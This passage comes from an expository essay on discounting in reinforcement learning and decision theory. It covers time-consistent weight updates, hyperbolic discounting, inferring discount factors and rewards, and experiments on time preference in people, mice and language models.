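new wᵢ = wᵢ × γᵢ(s,a).

Only the ratios between weights affect what the agent does. Pitis proves that, with this rule, a combined preference can meet all the conditions after every history.

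In the example, the weights on play and work both start at 1, and after a day they are 0.5 and 0.9. With these weights, always working is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for another day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she now works, as she planned.

We can write this as an MDP with γ = 0.9 by storing one number for each objective, the running product of γᵢ/γ. This number stays at 1 for work and is multiplied by 0.556 each day for play. A day of work always earns 0.3, while a day of play earns 0.5 at first, 0.278 the next day and 0.154 the day after. The reward for play falls every day whether or not the agent has played, so counting the days would work just as well here, although Pitis describes the agent as having to remember that it has already played. The stored weights hold more information than a count of days only when discount factors depend on the state or action.

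If we rescale the weights to add up to 1, the weight on play falls from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36 after one day. An agent that thought its daily chance of survival was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 would update its beliefs in the same way after surviving a day, because surviving is evidence about its chances. The person choosing between work and play has learned nothing about the value of play, so her only reason to give it less weight tomorrow is that doing so keeps her to today's plan.

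Economists use the same formula. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describes a social planner who weighs the utilities of two people with different discount factors. The planner's preferences are time-invariant if the planner uses the same weights every year, and time-consistent if the planner updates the weights. The preferences can't be both unless one person has all the weight. The conflict found in *Collective dynamic choice* arises because that paper in effect requires the group to keep its members' weights the same on every date.

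When the objectives belong to different people, updating the weights is harsh on the less patient. Suppose a planner divides income between two families with yearly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, equal starting weights, and satisfaction equal to the logarithm of consumption. The best division is proportional to the updated weights, so the less patient family gets 26% of the income after 100 years and 0.5% after 500. Pakhnin puts it informally: everyone except the most patient eventually starves. A sophisticated planner, who returns to equal weights every year and foresees doing so, always gives both families the same amount.

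### Rewards that grow without bound

Rewriting rewards works best in tasks that end. Hyperbolic weights shrink more slowly than γᵗ for any γ below 1, so d(t)/γᵗ eventually grows without limit. With k = 1/9 and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 100 becomes about 3,100. Raising γ to 0.99 only delays this growth. The same reward then becomes about 207 at step 1,000 and 2.4 million at step 2,000. The usual definition of an MDP requires bounded rewards, and a learning program would struggle with numbers that vary this much in size.

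Rewriting the rewards also cannot make the total value of a steady reward finite under hyperbolic discounting. Weights of 1/(1+kt)² make the total finite, but the rewritten rewards still grow without bound. The finite mix of exponential functions that Moghimi and colleagues use avoids both problems. After many steps, this mix shrinks at the rate of its largest discount factor, so using that factor as γ keeps the rewritten rewards bounded.

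With a state-dependent factor, z never exceeds 1 if γ is at least as large as every Γ(s,a). No γ below 1 can meet this condition if some factor exceeds 1. On the slippery version of the high path, where the factor is 1.2 and γ is 0.9, z grows by a third at each step, and a walker who hasn't slipped after ten steps earns 444 instead of 25. Her plan still has a finite value, but Chen and Allen would exclude this case because they require the accumulated discount factors to have a bounded sum along every possible course of events. For tasks with a fixed last step, they allow any nonnegative factors.

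### The first moment decides

All these constructions make the agent carry out her first plan. In the work and play example, work and play count equally on day 0, but by day 10 play has only 0.3% of the total weight. Suppose she would still like to weigh them equally on day 10. By those weights, a day of play would gain her 0.20. By the day-0 weights, it would lose her only 0.10, but the updated weights rule it out. The outcome depends on when she made her plan. If she had made it a day later, she would have had her day of play a day later.

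The economists John Ferejohn and Talbot Page showed in the 1970s that if a social ranking satisfies stationarity and Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences, the first generation is a dictator. *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* corrects their result by proving that no ranking satisfies both their version of stationarity and Arrow's conditions. A weaker version of stationarity is compatible with Arrow's conditions, but only if the first generation decides, the second decides only where the first is indifferent, and so on in order of birth.

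Giving every generation some weight from the start does not help much. If infinitely many generations have positive weights with a finite sum, finitely many early generations have nearly all the weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven have more than 99%. Pitis calls this a finite prefix dictatorship and considers it hardly better than rule by the first generation alone.

Another option is to choose the policy with the highest discounted value averaged over the states it visits, a criterion that favours no date. In the example, that policy is to always work, which is worth 3.00 on every day. The criterion is hard to defend because it rejects playing on day 0, which would raise that day's value to 3.20 without lowering the value on any later day.

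### Discounting the past

Pitis proposes two compromises, both of which rely on a discounting agent caring little about the distant future. One is to update the weights for N steps and then reset them, so that the agent plays once every N days. Playing once and then working for 30 days is worth 3.09 on day 0, more than always working, even if nothing afterwards has any value. The first self can therefore give up control after 30 days and still be better off.

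The other compromise, historical discounting, reduces the influence of past preferences gradually. The stored factor yᵢ for each objective now follows the rule

new yᵢ = η × yᵢγᵢ/γ_Σ + (1 − η) × wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight that the present self would choose and η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the agent keeps to its first plan, and with η = 0 it starts afresh at every step.

Pitis tests the rule on a person whose tastes change. Over the first ten days, she shifts from liking to play every day to liking to play occasionally. Under the later preference, the discount factor is 0.9 and play earns a reward only if she has not played recently. The last column gives the value of each outcome according to her preferences on the first day.

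| η | What she does | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, her first self loses only 0.002, and her later tastes still prevail eventually. The loss from this compromise is small because rewards after day 50 count for very little on day 0. It would be larger if the discount factor for work were close to 1.

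Historical discounting also depends on the combined discount factor γ_Σ, which the possibility theorem doesn't determine. Pitis suggests that it could be the highest of the individual factors, or whatever value makes the weights add up to 1, but regards the choice as a question about values that still needs an answer. When η = 1, the choice has no effect on behaviour because it rescales all the weights equally, but it does matter when η is lower. In the original example, with no change in tastes and η = 0.5, she prefers to play whenever the ratio of the weight on play to the weight on work is above 0.6. With γ_Σ = 0.9, this ratio settles at about 0.69, so she always plays. With γ_Σ = 0.5, it drops below 0.6 after two days, and from then on she always works.

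### Preferences that start afresh

Even with added memory, a fixed discount factor cannot represent preferences that restart at every moment. When the hyperbolic agent in the gym example plans, it ranks exercising above going home, but once at the gym it ranks going home higher. An MDP assigns each action one value at a given state and time, so it can reproduce either ranking of the choice at the gym but not both.

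When preferences restart, the weight on a reward depends both on when the reward arrives and on when the agent evaluates it. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) shows that adding a clock to the state, to record the time of evaluation, turns these time-dependent preferences into state-dependent ones. The preferences remain inconsistent, because the agent still judges the same future differently from different states.

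A designer could still write a reward that reproduces a naive agent's behaviour, by rewarding it for buying the membership and then going home. But by the agent's preferences at the start, that outcome is worth −1, less than going home immediately, so the reward would reproduce its behaviour without representing its preferences. Skalse and Abate conclude that for such agents there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. We have to choose a rule for settling the conflict, such as keeping to the first plan or looking for an equilibrium, before there is a single objective to represent.

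The table compares what each approach can represent when the original state reveals neither the time nor the agent's history.

| Preferences | Fixed γ | Fixed γ with memory | Γ(s,a) without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same discount factor for every reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights tied to dates, such as a lease that ends | No | Yes, with a clock | No |
| Hyperbolic weights set once, at the start | No | Yes, with a clock, but rewards grow without bound if the task never ends | No |
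| The cliff walker's preferences | No, though it gets the best plan right | Yes, with a running product | Yes |
| Work and play with different discount factors | No | Yes, with one weight per objective | No |
| Aversion to risk in the total reward | No | Yes, with a running total, if the task ends | No |
| Hyperbolic weights that restart at every step | No | No | No |

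## Whether changing the discount factor changes the goal

A designer who adds a clock to the state can choose any discount factor γ without changing any policy's value at the start, as long as she adjusts the rewards to compensate. Engineers who lower γ to stabilize training usually leave the rewards unchanged, and then even a small change in γ can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after five steps. The later reward is worth 2γ⁵ now, so the agent waits if γ is above about 0.87 and takes the immediate reward if γ is below that.

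### Where the best policy changes

Richard Smallwood proved in 1966 that, in a finite MDP, the possible values of γ, from 0 up to 1, divide into finitely many intervals, and within each interval the same policy stays optimal. As in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, this is because two policies' values can cross at only finitely many values of γ. Smallwood also showed that the best policies in neighbouring intervals differ in just one state, and that at the boundary they have the same value in every state. If several states switch at the same γ, we can treat them as switching one at a time.

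Increasing an agent's patience can reverse its choice more than once. For example, suppose a venture pays 1 immediately, costs 3 at the next step and pays 2.2 at the step after that. Its value is 1 − 3γ + 2.2γ², which is positive if γ is below about 0.58 or above about 0.78, so an agent with γ between those values refuses. A less patient agent accepts because it discounts the cost heavily, and a more patient one accepts because it gives enough weight to the final payment.

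Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?*, use Smallwood's result in reverse to work out an agent's γ from its policy. They list every policy that differs from the observed one in a single state, and for each they solve a polynomial equation for the values of γ at which the two policies tie. Any interval in which the observed policy is optimal must begin and end at one of these values, or at 0 or 1, so the last step is to check in which of the gaps between these points the policy is optimal.

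One policy narrows γ only to a range. If the owner of the worn machine sends it away for five days, her γ is at least 0.87. If she would refuse a ten-day stay for the same improvement, her γ is also at most about 0.93. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tested this idea on simulated agents with γ = 0.9, in problems with between 10 and 100 states. They changed the rewards and transition probabilities twenty times and kept only the values of γ that fitted every observed policy. In two of the four simulations, the remaining values all rounded to 0.90. In the other two, they ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 and from 0.87 to 0.91.

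These conditions are favourable because the observer sees the agent's whole policy and knows every reward, and the agent makes no mistakes. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also consider agents that fall slightly short of the best policy, which widens the range of possible γ. If an owner who refits her machine might be settling for 90% of the best possible value, her γ could be as low as 0.85. The assumption that the rewards are known matters even more, as shown below.

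### Random resets compared with a lower γ

If γ were only part of the training method, changing it should affect how quickly an agent learns but not what it ends up doing. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) compares γ with stochastic resetting, which does work this way. At every training step, the agent has a fixed chance of being returned to its starting point. It keeps everything it has learned and never includes the jump in its calculations.

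One of their tests is a large grid with a cliff along the bottom edge, between the start and the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, while falling gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. After each move there is a 0.5% chance that wind blows the agent three squares towards the cliff. They calculated the best route exactly for several values of γ. At γ = 0.99 the best route is short and runs near the edge. At 0.7 and 0.5 the best routes are longer and stay further away, because the goal is at least twenty moves off and discounting removes most of its reward's value, while a fall could happen on the next move.

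Resetting at a moderate rate made the agent learn faster, while lowering γ changed the route and hardly affected the speed of learning. This illustrates the difference between changing a method and changing an objective. However, resets leave the best policy unchanged because Zhou and colleagues kept them out of the calculations, so this is not an experimental finding. Had the resets been included, the agent would have learned to plan for them, much as an agent that might die at any step does. Zhou and colleagues also claim that the best policy is unchanged only for agents that store a separate value for each state and action. A neural network's estimates depend on which states it sees most, and resets change that.

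The comparison also holds the rewards fixed. Someone who thinks γ is a convenience could reply that an engineer who changes γ should change the rewards too.

### Trading γ against the rewards

In a weak sense this is always possible. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, we can reward the agent with 1 when it follows the policy and 0 when it doesn't, which makes the policy optimal for every γ below 1. Pitis proves the stronger result that the rewards can also be chosen to keep the optimal values the same.

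Let U*(s,a) be the true utility of taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible afterwards, and let U*(s) be the utility of the best action in s. The true preferences need only satisfy Pitis's axioms, so their discount factor may vary with state and action. Choose any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and set

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)],

where E[U*(s′)] is the average of U* over the possible next states. The proof is short:

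1. Rearranging the definition gives U*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[U*(s′)].
2. Taking the best action on both sides gives U*(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γE[U*(s′)]].
3. This is the Bellman equation of an MDP with rewards R and discount factor γ. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the MDP's optimal values are exactly U*.
4. By step 1, each action is then also worth U*(s,a) in the MDP, so the same actions are best.
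5. Any other reward function that gave these optimal values would have to satisfy the equation in step 1, which leaves only one possible R.

Pitis calls the result the optimizing MDP. It matters for inferring γ from behaviour, because an observer who doesn't know the rewards can't learn anything about γ from a policy that is optimal in one environment. For every γ, some reward function makes that policy optimal.

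The theorem is less useful for constructing R, because the designer must already know U*, and so must already have solved the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

### Worse policies can change places

The optimizing MDP matches the true utilities of the best policy and of any single departure from it, but may not match those of a policy that keeps departing from it. The cliff walker example used the rewards of the optimizing MDP for γ = 0.9, and these rank the walker's two inferior paths in the wrong order.

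The same thing can happen when the true preferences have a constant discount factor. Suppose the owner of the worn machine has γ = 0.9 and can also sell it today for 11. If a programmer wants to use γ = 0.5 instead, then under the formula he has to raise the reward for running the worn machine from 1 to 5.72 a day and the reward for running the refitted machine from 2 to 10, and give a reward of between 5.25 and 8 for each day in the workshop.

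| Plan | Original rewards, γ = 0.9 | Original rewards, γ = 0.5 | Adjusted rewards, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the machine today | 11.81 | 0.13 | 11.81 |
| Sell it today | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Run it for ever | 10.00 | 2.00 | 11.45 |

With the original rewards, lowering γ to 0.5 makes refitting the machine the worst plan instead of the best. The adjusted rewards make refitting the best plan again and give it the right value, but they also make running the machine forever better than selling it.

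Running the machine for one more day before refitting it is a mistake that loses 0.18 in both MDPs. Never refitting it repeats this mistake every day, and the discounted losses add up to 1.81 with a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.36 with a discount factor of 0.5. Selling the machine loses 0.81 once, so it is better than running it for ever when the discount factor is 0.9 and worse when it is 0.5.

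Pitis gives a general formula in which a policy's true shortfall is a linear function of its shortfalls in the optimizing MDP, so an agent that comes close enough to the best policy there also comes close in reality. But the formula does not preserve order, so an agent can improve its score in that MDP while getting worse by its true preferences. Pitis regards this as potentially serious because an agent with a complicated goal may never find the optimal policy, and people certainly don't. One option Pitis suggests is to first choose between a few broad aims, where true preferences are easier to state, and then use a separate MDP to pursue each.

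Even an agent that never makes a mistake can go wrong if its circumstances change. If the workshop closes for good, the owner would sell the machine, since 11 is more than 10, but the agent with the adjusted rewards would keep running it. The ranking of the other plans made no difference while the best plan was available, but now it determines what the agent does.

### What counts as a goal

Whether changing γ changes the goal therefore depends on what a goal is. If a goal is just the best behaviour in one environment, changing the rewards can offset any change in γ. If a goal is a ranking of all possible outcomes, this usually isn't possible unless the state includes the current time.

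In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to Bob, a learning agent, by choosing a reward function. The paper argues that a task is more than its optimal policy. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever, though Alice surely thinks it is. The paper therefore allows a task to be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

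Abel and colleagues assume that γ is part of the environment, like the states and transition probabilities, rather than part of this richer idea of a task. They are not entirely consistent, since they also say that Alice "perhaps chooses γ" and check whether choosing it would help her. Choosing γ doesn't always help; for example, no choice of γ lets a Markov reward convey the goal of turning in opposite directions in two successive states.

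To find a reward function, they first calculate, for each policy, how many times Bob can expect to take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted by γ. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each comparison Alice makes between two policies is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard algorithm, linear programming, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none. The inequalities depend on the discount factor, which is fixed before the search begins, so the result can depend on it too.

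For example, suppose Bob can clean or rest at each of three steps, and there is only one state. Alice ranks four trajectories, from best to worst:

1. clean, clean, clean
2. rest, clean, clean
3. clean, rest, rest
4. rest, rest, rest

She prefers the first trajectory to the last, so cleaning must earn more than resting. She also prefers cleaning at the last two steps to cleaning only at the first, which requires γ + γ² > 1, so γ must be above about 0.62. With γ = 0.5, no Markov reward represents her ranking, even though a reward of 1 for cleaning still makes her favourite trajectory optimal.

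So a full ranking puts limits on γ. If Alice also ranks gambles between trajectories, her preferences can determine γ exactly, as they do under the axiom of Bowling and colleagues. The 2021 paper covers which rewards will get a particular learner, with γ already fixed, to do a task in a particular environment, while Bowling and colleagues study what conditions Alice's preferences must meet for some reward and discount to represent them.

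Bowling and colleagues also object to defining a goal by the behaviour that achieves it. If a goal is just a policy, whoever states the goal has already worked out what to do, and the agent only has to carry out instructions. This is a good objection if the agent is meant to discover how to achieve something. It also counts against treating γ and the rewards as interchangeable, because the rewards that compensate for a new γ contain the solution too.

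Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task may be expressible by some reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Alice may therefore have to know exactly which environment Bob will act in. Rewards adjusted to suit a convenient γ have the same weakness, as the example of the workshop closing showed. Treating γ as adjustable does no harm if the agent will only ever face one known environment and will find the best policy there, but few agents meet both conditions.

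### Rewards inferred under the wrong discount

The dependence between rewards and discounting also makes it harder to learn a person's goals by watching her. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by assuming a model of how people choose and then looking for rewards that would explain their choices. Skalse and Abate ask what happens if we infer rewards from someone and then give them to a program that discounts differently than she does.

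Suppose a woman chooses between a reward now and a larger one after five steps, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1/9. She doesn't always choose the better option, but she does so more often the bigger the difference in value. Consider two hypotheses about her rewards:

| Rewards (now, in five steps) | Values to her | Values with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 and 1.29 | 1.00 and 1.18 |
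| 4 and 6.67 | 4.00 and 4.29 | 4.00 and 3.94 |

Waiting is better for her by 0.29 under both hypotheses, so she behaves the same way under each, and we can't tell which is true however often we watch her make this choice. But a program with γ = 0.9 would wait with the rewards in the first row and take the immediate reward with those in the second.

The construction adds some amount x to the immediate reward and x/d(t) to the one that arrives after t steps, where d is her discount function. Both options then improve by x under her weights, but by different amounts under any other weight at that delay. Skalse and Abate use this construction to prove that if two discount functions differ at any delay that could occur in a task with a given number of states, there is an environment in which the problem arises whatever the true rewards are. The result holds whether the person is resolute, naive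 or sophisticated.

That theorem promises only one troublesome environment, which might be a strange one. A companion theorem covers nearly all tasks of bounded length, provided the two discount functions differ at a delay of one step. The task only has to contain a state, other than the final one, that the agent can make more or less likely to reach. Add 9 to the reward for entering that state and take 10 off every reward for leaving it. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the two changes cancel, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. For an agent with γ = 0.99, passing through the state now costs an extra 0.9. So the problem isn't confined to hyperbolic discounting, and getting an exponential discounter's γ slightly wrong is enough to cause it. (The example in the table needs the more limited theorem, because hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/9 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 agree about the first step.)

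Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning may not be enough to capture the preferences of people who don't discount exponentially. Their theorems show that these people's behaviour is compatible with a misleading reward function, but not that a learning program would infer it. Other evidence, such as behaviour in several environments or answers to direct questions about the rewards, could rule that function out. Still, the theorems mean that a list of rewards is an incomplete description of what someone wants without the discount function under which it was inferred.

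### The length of a step

A simpler reason why γ itself can't be part of a goal is that it is a factor per step, and the programmer often chooses the length of a step. A factor of 0.99 per second is the same as 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 per minute. Pitis compares this to interest, where the same loan has a higher rate per year than per month.

Two versions of a robot can have different discount factors and the same goal. If a robot makes one decision a second with γ = 0.99, its effective horizon is 100 seconds. If an engineer speeds it up to ten decisions a second and leaves γ alone, the horizon shrinks to 10 seconds, and the robot may start to neglect outcomes that used to affect its decisions. To keep the robot's preferences the same, she has to raise γ to about 0.999 and divide by ten any reward that it collects continuously.

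Both robots discount at the same rate per unit of time, about 1% per second. This rate is −ln(γ)/Δ, where Δ is the length of a step. If discounting is part of a goal, it can only be as a rate of this kind, except in tasks such as chess, where the number of moves matters and the time on the clock does not. Stating the rate also makes it easier to judge whether anyone has such a preference. For example, at 1% per second, a reward an hour away has less than a million-billionth of its full weight.

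Steps can also differ in length within a single task. The owner of the worn machine could treat the stay in the workshop as one action that takes five days. The discount factor for that action is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while the factor for running the machine for a day is still 0.9. Her discount factor now depends on what she does, although her impatience per day is constant. A factor that varies with state and action may therefore reflect only how long actions take. We can tell whether someone cares about the future differently in different situations, as the cliff walker does, only after accounting for these differences in duration.

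## What the choices of people and language models show

Much of the debate about hyperbolic discounting starts from the claim that people discount this way. The evidence comes mostly from choices between sums of money, and researchers disagree about whether those choices show how people value the future.

### The classic studies

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years instead of $15 immediately. Their median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which correspond to yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. At the one-month rate, they would have wanted more than $14 quadrillion in ten years.

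The psychologists Green, Fristoe and Myerson tested for reversals directly in 1994. They offered people a choice between two hypothetical sums, a smaller one soon or a larger one later, then added the same delay to both. People who took the smaller sum when it was close tended to switch to the larger one when both were far away, as in the $100 and $110 example.

Frederick and colleagues reviewed studies of time discounting in 2002 and concluded that the exponential model has little empirical support. But they didn't think a hyperbolic function should simply replace it. Estimates of yearly discount rates ran from below zero to infinity, and the rates no longer fell with delay once the reviewers excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. They advised economists to stop looking for the right discount function and to study the separate motives behind people's choices.

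Thaler and Green's group both compared answers people gave at a single point in time, so they tested stationarity. To test time consistency, a researcher has to ask the same people about the same payments again later.

### The same students four weeks later

Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 and sums from $99 to $110 a week later. In one list the $100 was immediate, and in another it was four weeks away. Four weeks later, the students chose again between the same two dates as in the second list, so the $100 was now immediate. A few randomly chosen students in each class received real payments at these stakes, and the rest received payments from similar lists that started at $10. A coin toss decided whether a student's earlier or later choices between those two dates counted.

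Each student has three numbers, one for the lowest delayed sum she accepted in each list. The first two are equal if her preferences are stationary, the first and third if they are time-invariant, and the second and third if they are time-consistent. Any two of these equalities imply the third, so only five patterns are possible. Halevy ran a second version, with a five-week gap, in which students didn't know that they would face the same choices again.

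| Properties satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

In the main experiment, 56% of the students were stationary, 48% were time-consistent and 45% were time-invariant. A researcher who saw only the first session and assumed time invariance would have misjudged the time consistency of 40 students. Of these, 25 looked consistent but later changed their choices, and 15 looked inconsistent but kept to theirs.

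Only 3 of the 117 students fitted the textbook account of present bias, in which preferences are time-invariant and a person is less willing to wait when the sooner payment is immediate. In the second version, 5 of 59 did. Among the students who changed their choices in the main experiment, 37 became more impatient and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily be due to chance. Some of the changes may only reflect imprecise answers, since the share of students who are time-consistent rises to 60% if we ignore differences of $1.

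### Cash and trust

Choices about money may reflect a person's finances more than her preferences. On average, Halevy's students wanted about $3.70 extra to wait a week for $100, an annual rate of roughly 560% with compounding. Someone who can borrow at 20% a year should accept a far lower rate, however impatient she is, because she can take the later payment and borrow if she wants to spend sooner.

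A student who has run out of cash and can't borrow may take whatever is available today, but be willing to wait when she has money again a month later. Halevy found signs of this in 25 students who took the $100 every time in at least one of the two lists where it was immediate. They were about a fifth of the sample but 18 of the 37 students who became more impatient. Without them, the time-consistent share rises only to 55%, so cash shortages explain part of the inconsistency but far from all.

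Initial distrust of the experimenter, as in the survival reading of discounting, could explain the choices of about half of the 15 students who were time-consistent but not stationary. The others were less patient about the later payments than about the immediate one. Halevy suggests they may have expected to miss more classes towards the end of term.

### Mistakes in the calculation

Working out what a delayed payment is worth is hard, and people may do it badly. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this by removing the delay. They asked people to value, for example, $50 that had "shrunk" by 4% twelve times, and paid them immediately. The payment is worth 50 × 0.96¹² ≈ $30.64, and any other valuation is a mistake that can lose them money.

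The answers formed almost the same hyperbolic pattern as answers about real delays. People undervalued a payment that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued one that had shrunk many times. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to their answers gave β = 0.85, although the correct answers have β = 1. Among 500 participants who did both tasks, answers without delays had a correlation of 0.34 with answers with delays.

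A simple error can produce this pattern. Suppose someone has a true discount factor of 0.96 per month, but finds the calculation difficult and gives an answer halfway between the right one and 50%. She values a payment one month away at 73% of its size instead of 96%, and one four years away at 32% instead of 14%. Judging by her answers, she discounts at 27% a month over one month but only about 2% a month over four years.

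Two further tests by Enke and colleagues support this explanation. People who were confident in their answers about real delays discounted almost exponentially. People's answers also became more hyperbolic when the researchers made the problems harder by writing the sums or delays as algebraic expressions. In related work, Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their choices were more likely to follow expert advice, which makes sense if they suspected they had made a mistake.

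This weakens Thaler's evidence more than that of Green and his colleagues, because Thaler inferred declining impatience from the shape of a curve, and the calculation errors distort that shape. Enke and colleagues found that the errors do not bias estimates of present bias made by adding the same delay to both payments. Halevy's first two lists allow that comparison. On average, the students wanted slightly more compensation for waiting when both payments were distant ($4.21) than when one was immediate ($3.68). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but present bias would have produced the opposite pattern.

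### Money and work

Present bias in money choices is small on average. A 2021 meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all based on experiments in which people divided a budget between an earlier and a later date. The average β was about 0.95 to 0.97, and the researchers found signs that studies with stronger present bias were somewhat more likely to be published. With β = 0.96 and γ close to 1, a person would take $100 today over $104 next week but would wait for the $104 if both payments were a month further away. If the later payment were $105, she would wait in both cases.

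The estimates varied widely, mainly with the type of reward. Present bias tended to be stronger when people divided up something other than money, although correcting for selective publication weakened this difference. Money is a poor test because people don't have to spend it on the day they receive it, whereas they feel the unpleasantness of work while they are doing it.

In 2015 Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked students to divide tedious tasks between two dates, and asked them again when the first date arrived. They estimated β at about 0.90 for work, compared with 0.97 for money. Students with more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding commitment to their earlier plan. These results are better evidence that preferences change than any choice between payments, because neither borrowing nor distrust of the experimenter explains why someone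 would put off work and also want to stop herself from putting it off.

### Neurons with different discount factors

Hyperbolic behaviour could also arise from a brain that uses many exponential discount factors at once. Paul Masset, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Nature* in 2025, based on recordings of dopamine neurons in mice. These neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward, which is also the error signal in many reinforcement learning algorithms. Their response to a cue announcing a reward fell as the delay before the reward grew, steeply in some neurons and only slightly in others. The neurons' discount factors were correlated across two tasks, so the factor seems to be a property of the cell.

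Averaging such neurons would give a roughly hyperbolic curve, on the same principle as the hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues.

The recordings don't show how the brain combines these signals when an animal chooses. A brain might also keep several discount factors because they help it learn, as they apparently helped that agent. So the neural evidence is compatible with both the view that discounting is part of the method and the view that hyperbolic preferences are real.

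### Language models choosing between sums of money

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) put the same questions to language models, asking them to choose between $1,000 immediately and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the sum that a model valued as highly as the immediate $1,000. If that sum was $2,000 at 12 months, the model's discount weight for that delay was 0.5.

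The discount weights for GPT-4o lay close to a hyperbola, and an exponential curve fitted them badly. Across models, higher scores on a test of general knowledge went with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential fit.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a curve alone doesn't establish this. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away only 1.6% of its full weight, while an exponential agent with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 55%. They also left out models whose choices didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend may not hold for language models in general. Because the smaller payment was always immediate, as in Thaler's study, the experiment can't distinguish hyperbolic preferences from errors like those Enke and colleagues found in people.

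Many smaller models show no orderly discounting. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week. An agent with any discount function should require a larger premium for a longer wait, but most of the models didn't. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, required a smaller premium as the delay grew, even when it reasoned before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B came closest to the pattern that all discount functions predict. Fitting a discount function to the other models would be misleading, because their choices don't show it.

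### Unstable answers

A model's apparent patience can also depend on how it is measured. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Qwen3-4B a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and money later. Its answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate k of 0.0025 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so it looked about five times as patient. They then varied the delayed sum in each question until the model changed its answer. These switching points implied an average k of 0.076, about thirty times the first estimate.

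When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it often refused to switch to the later payment, even for 20 times the money. It chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week and explained that immediate money is useful. With k = 0.0025, it should have preferred any payment above $31.54 in a week.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some models' choices depended heavily on which option was listed first. The table shows how often each model chose the later payment when the prompt mentioned no deadline.

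| Model | Six-month option listed first | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's average of 55% looks like near-indifference but mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so a strong order effect in their data would look like indifference too. The choices of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are much more stable and suggest that both models generally lean towards the larger, later payment.

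A model can answer consistently in one setting and still choose badly in another. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always preferred the ten-year payment when there was no deadline. When the prompt gave a deadline of between one and five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time, but the model still chose the ten-year payment about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. The strongest commercial models in the comparison chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

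### Looking inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce these choices. In one method, they copied internal activity from a run with one prompt into a run with another and measured the effect on the answer. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially a component in layer 24 that moves information between words. The model's internal activity represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. The model converted this information into a choice between the short-term and long-term options at the boundary between the user's message and its reply.

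The researchers could also use these layers to predict how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, so the layers aren't devoted to time preference.

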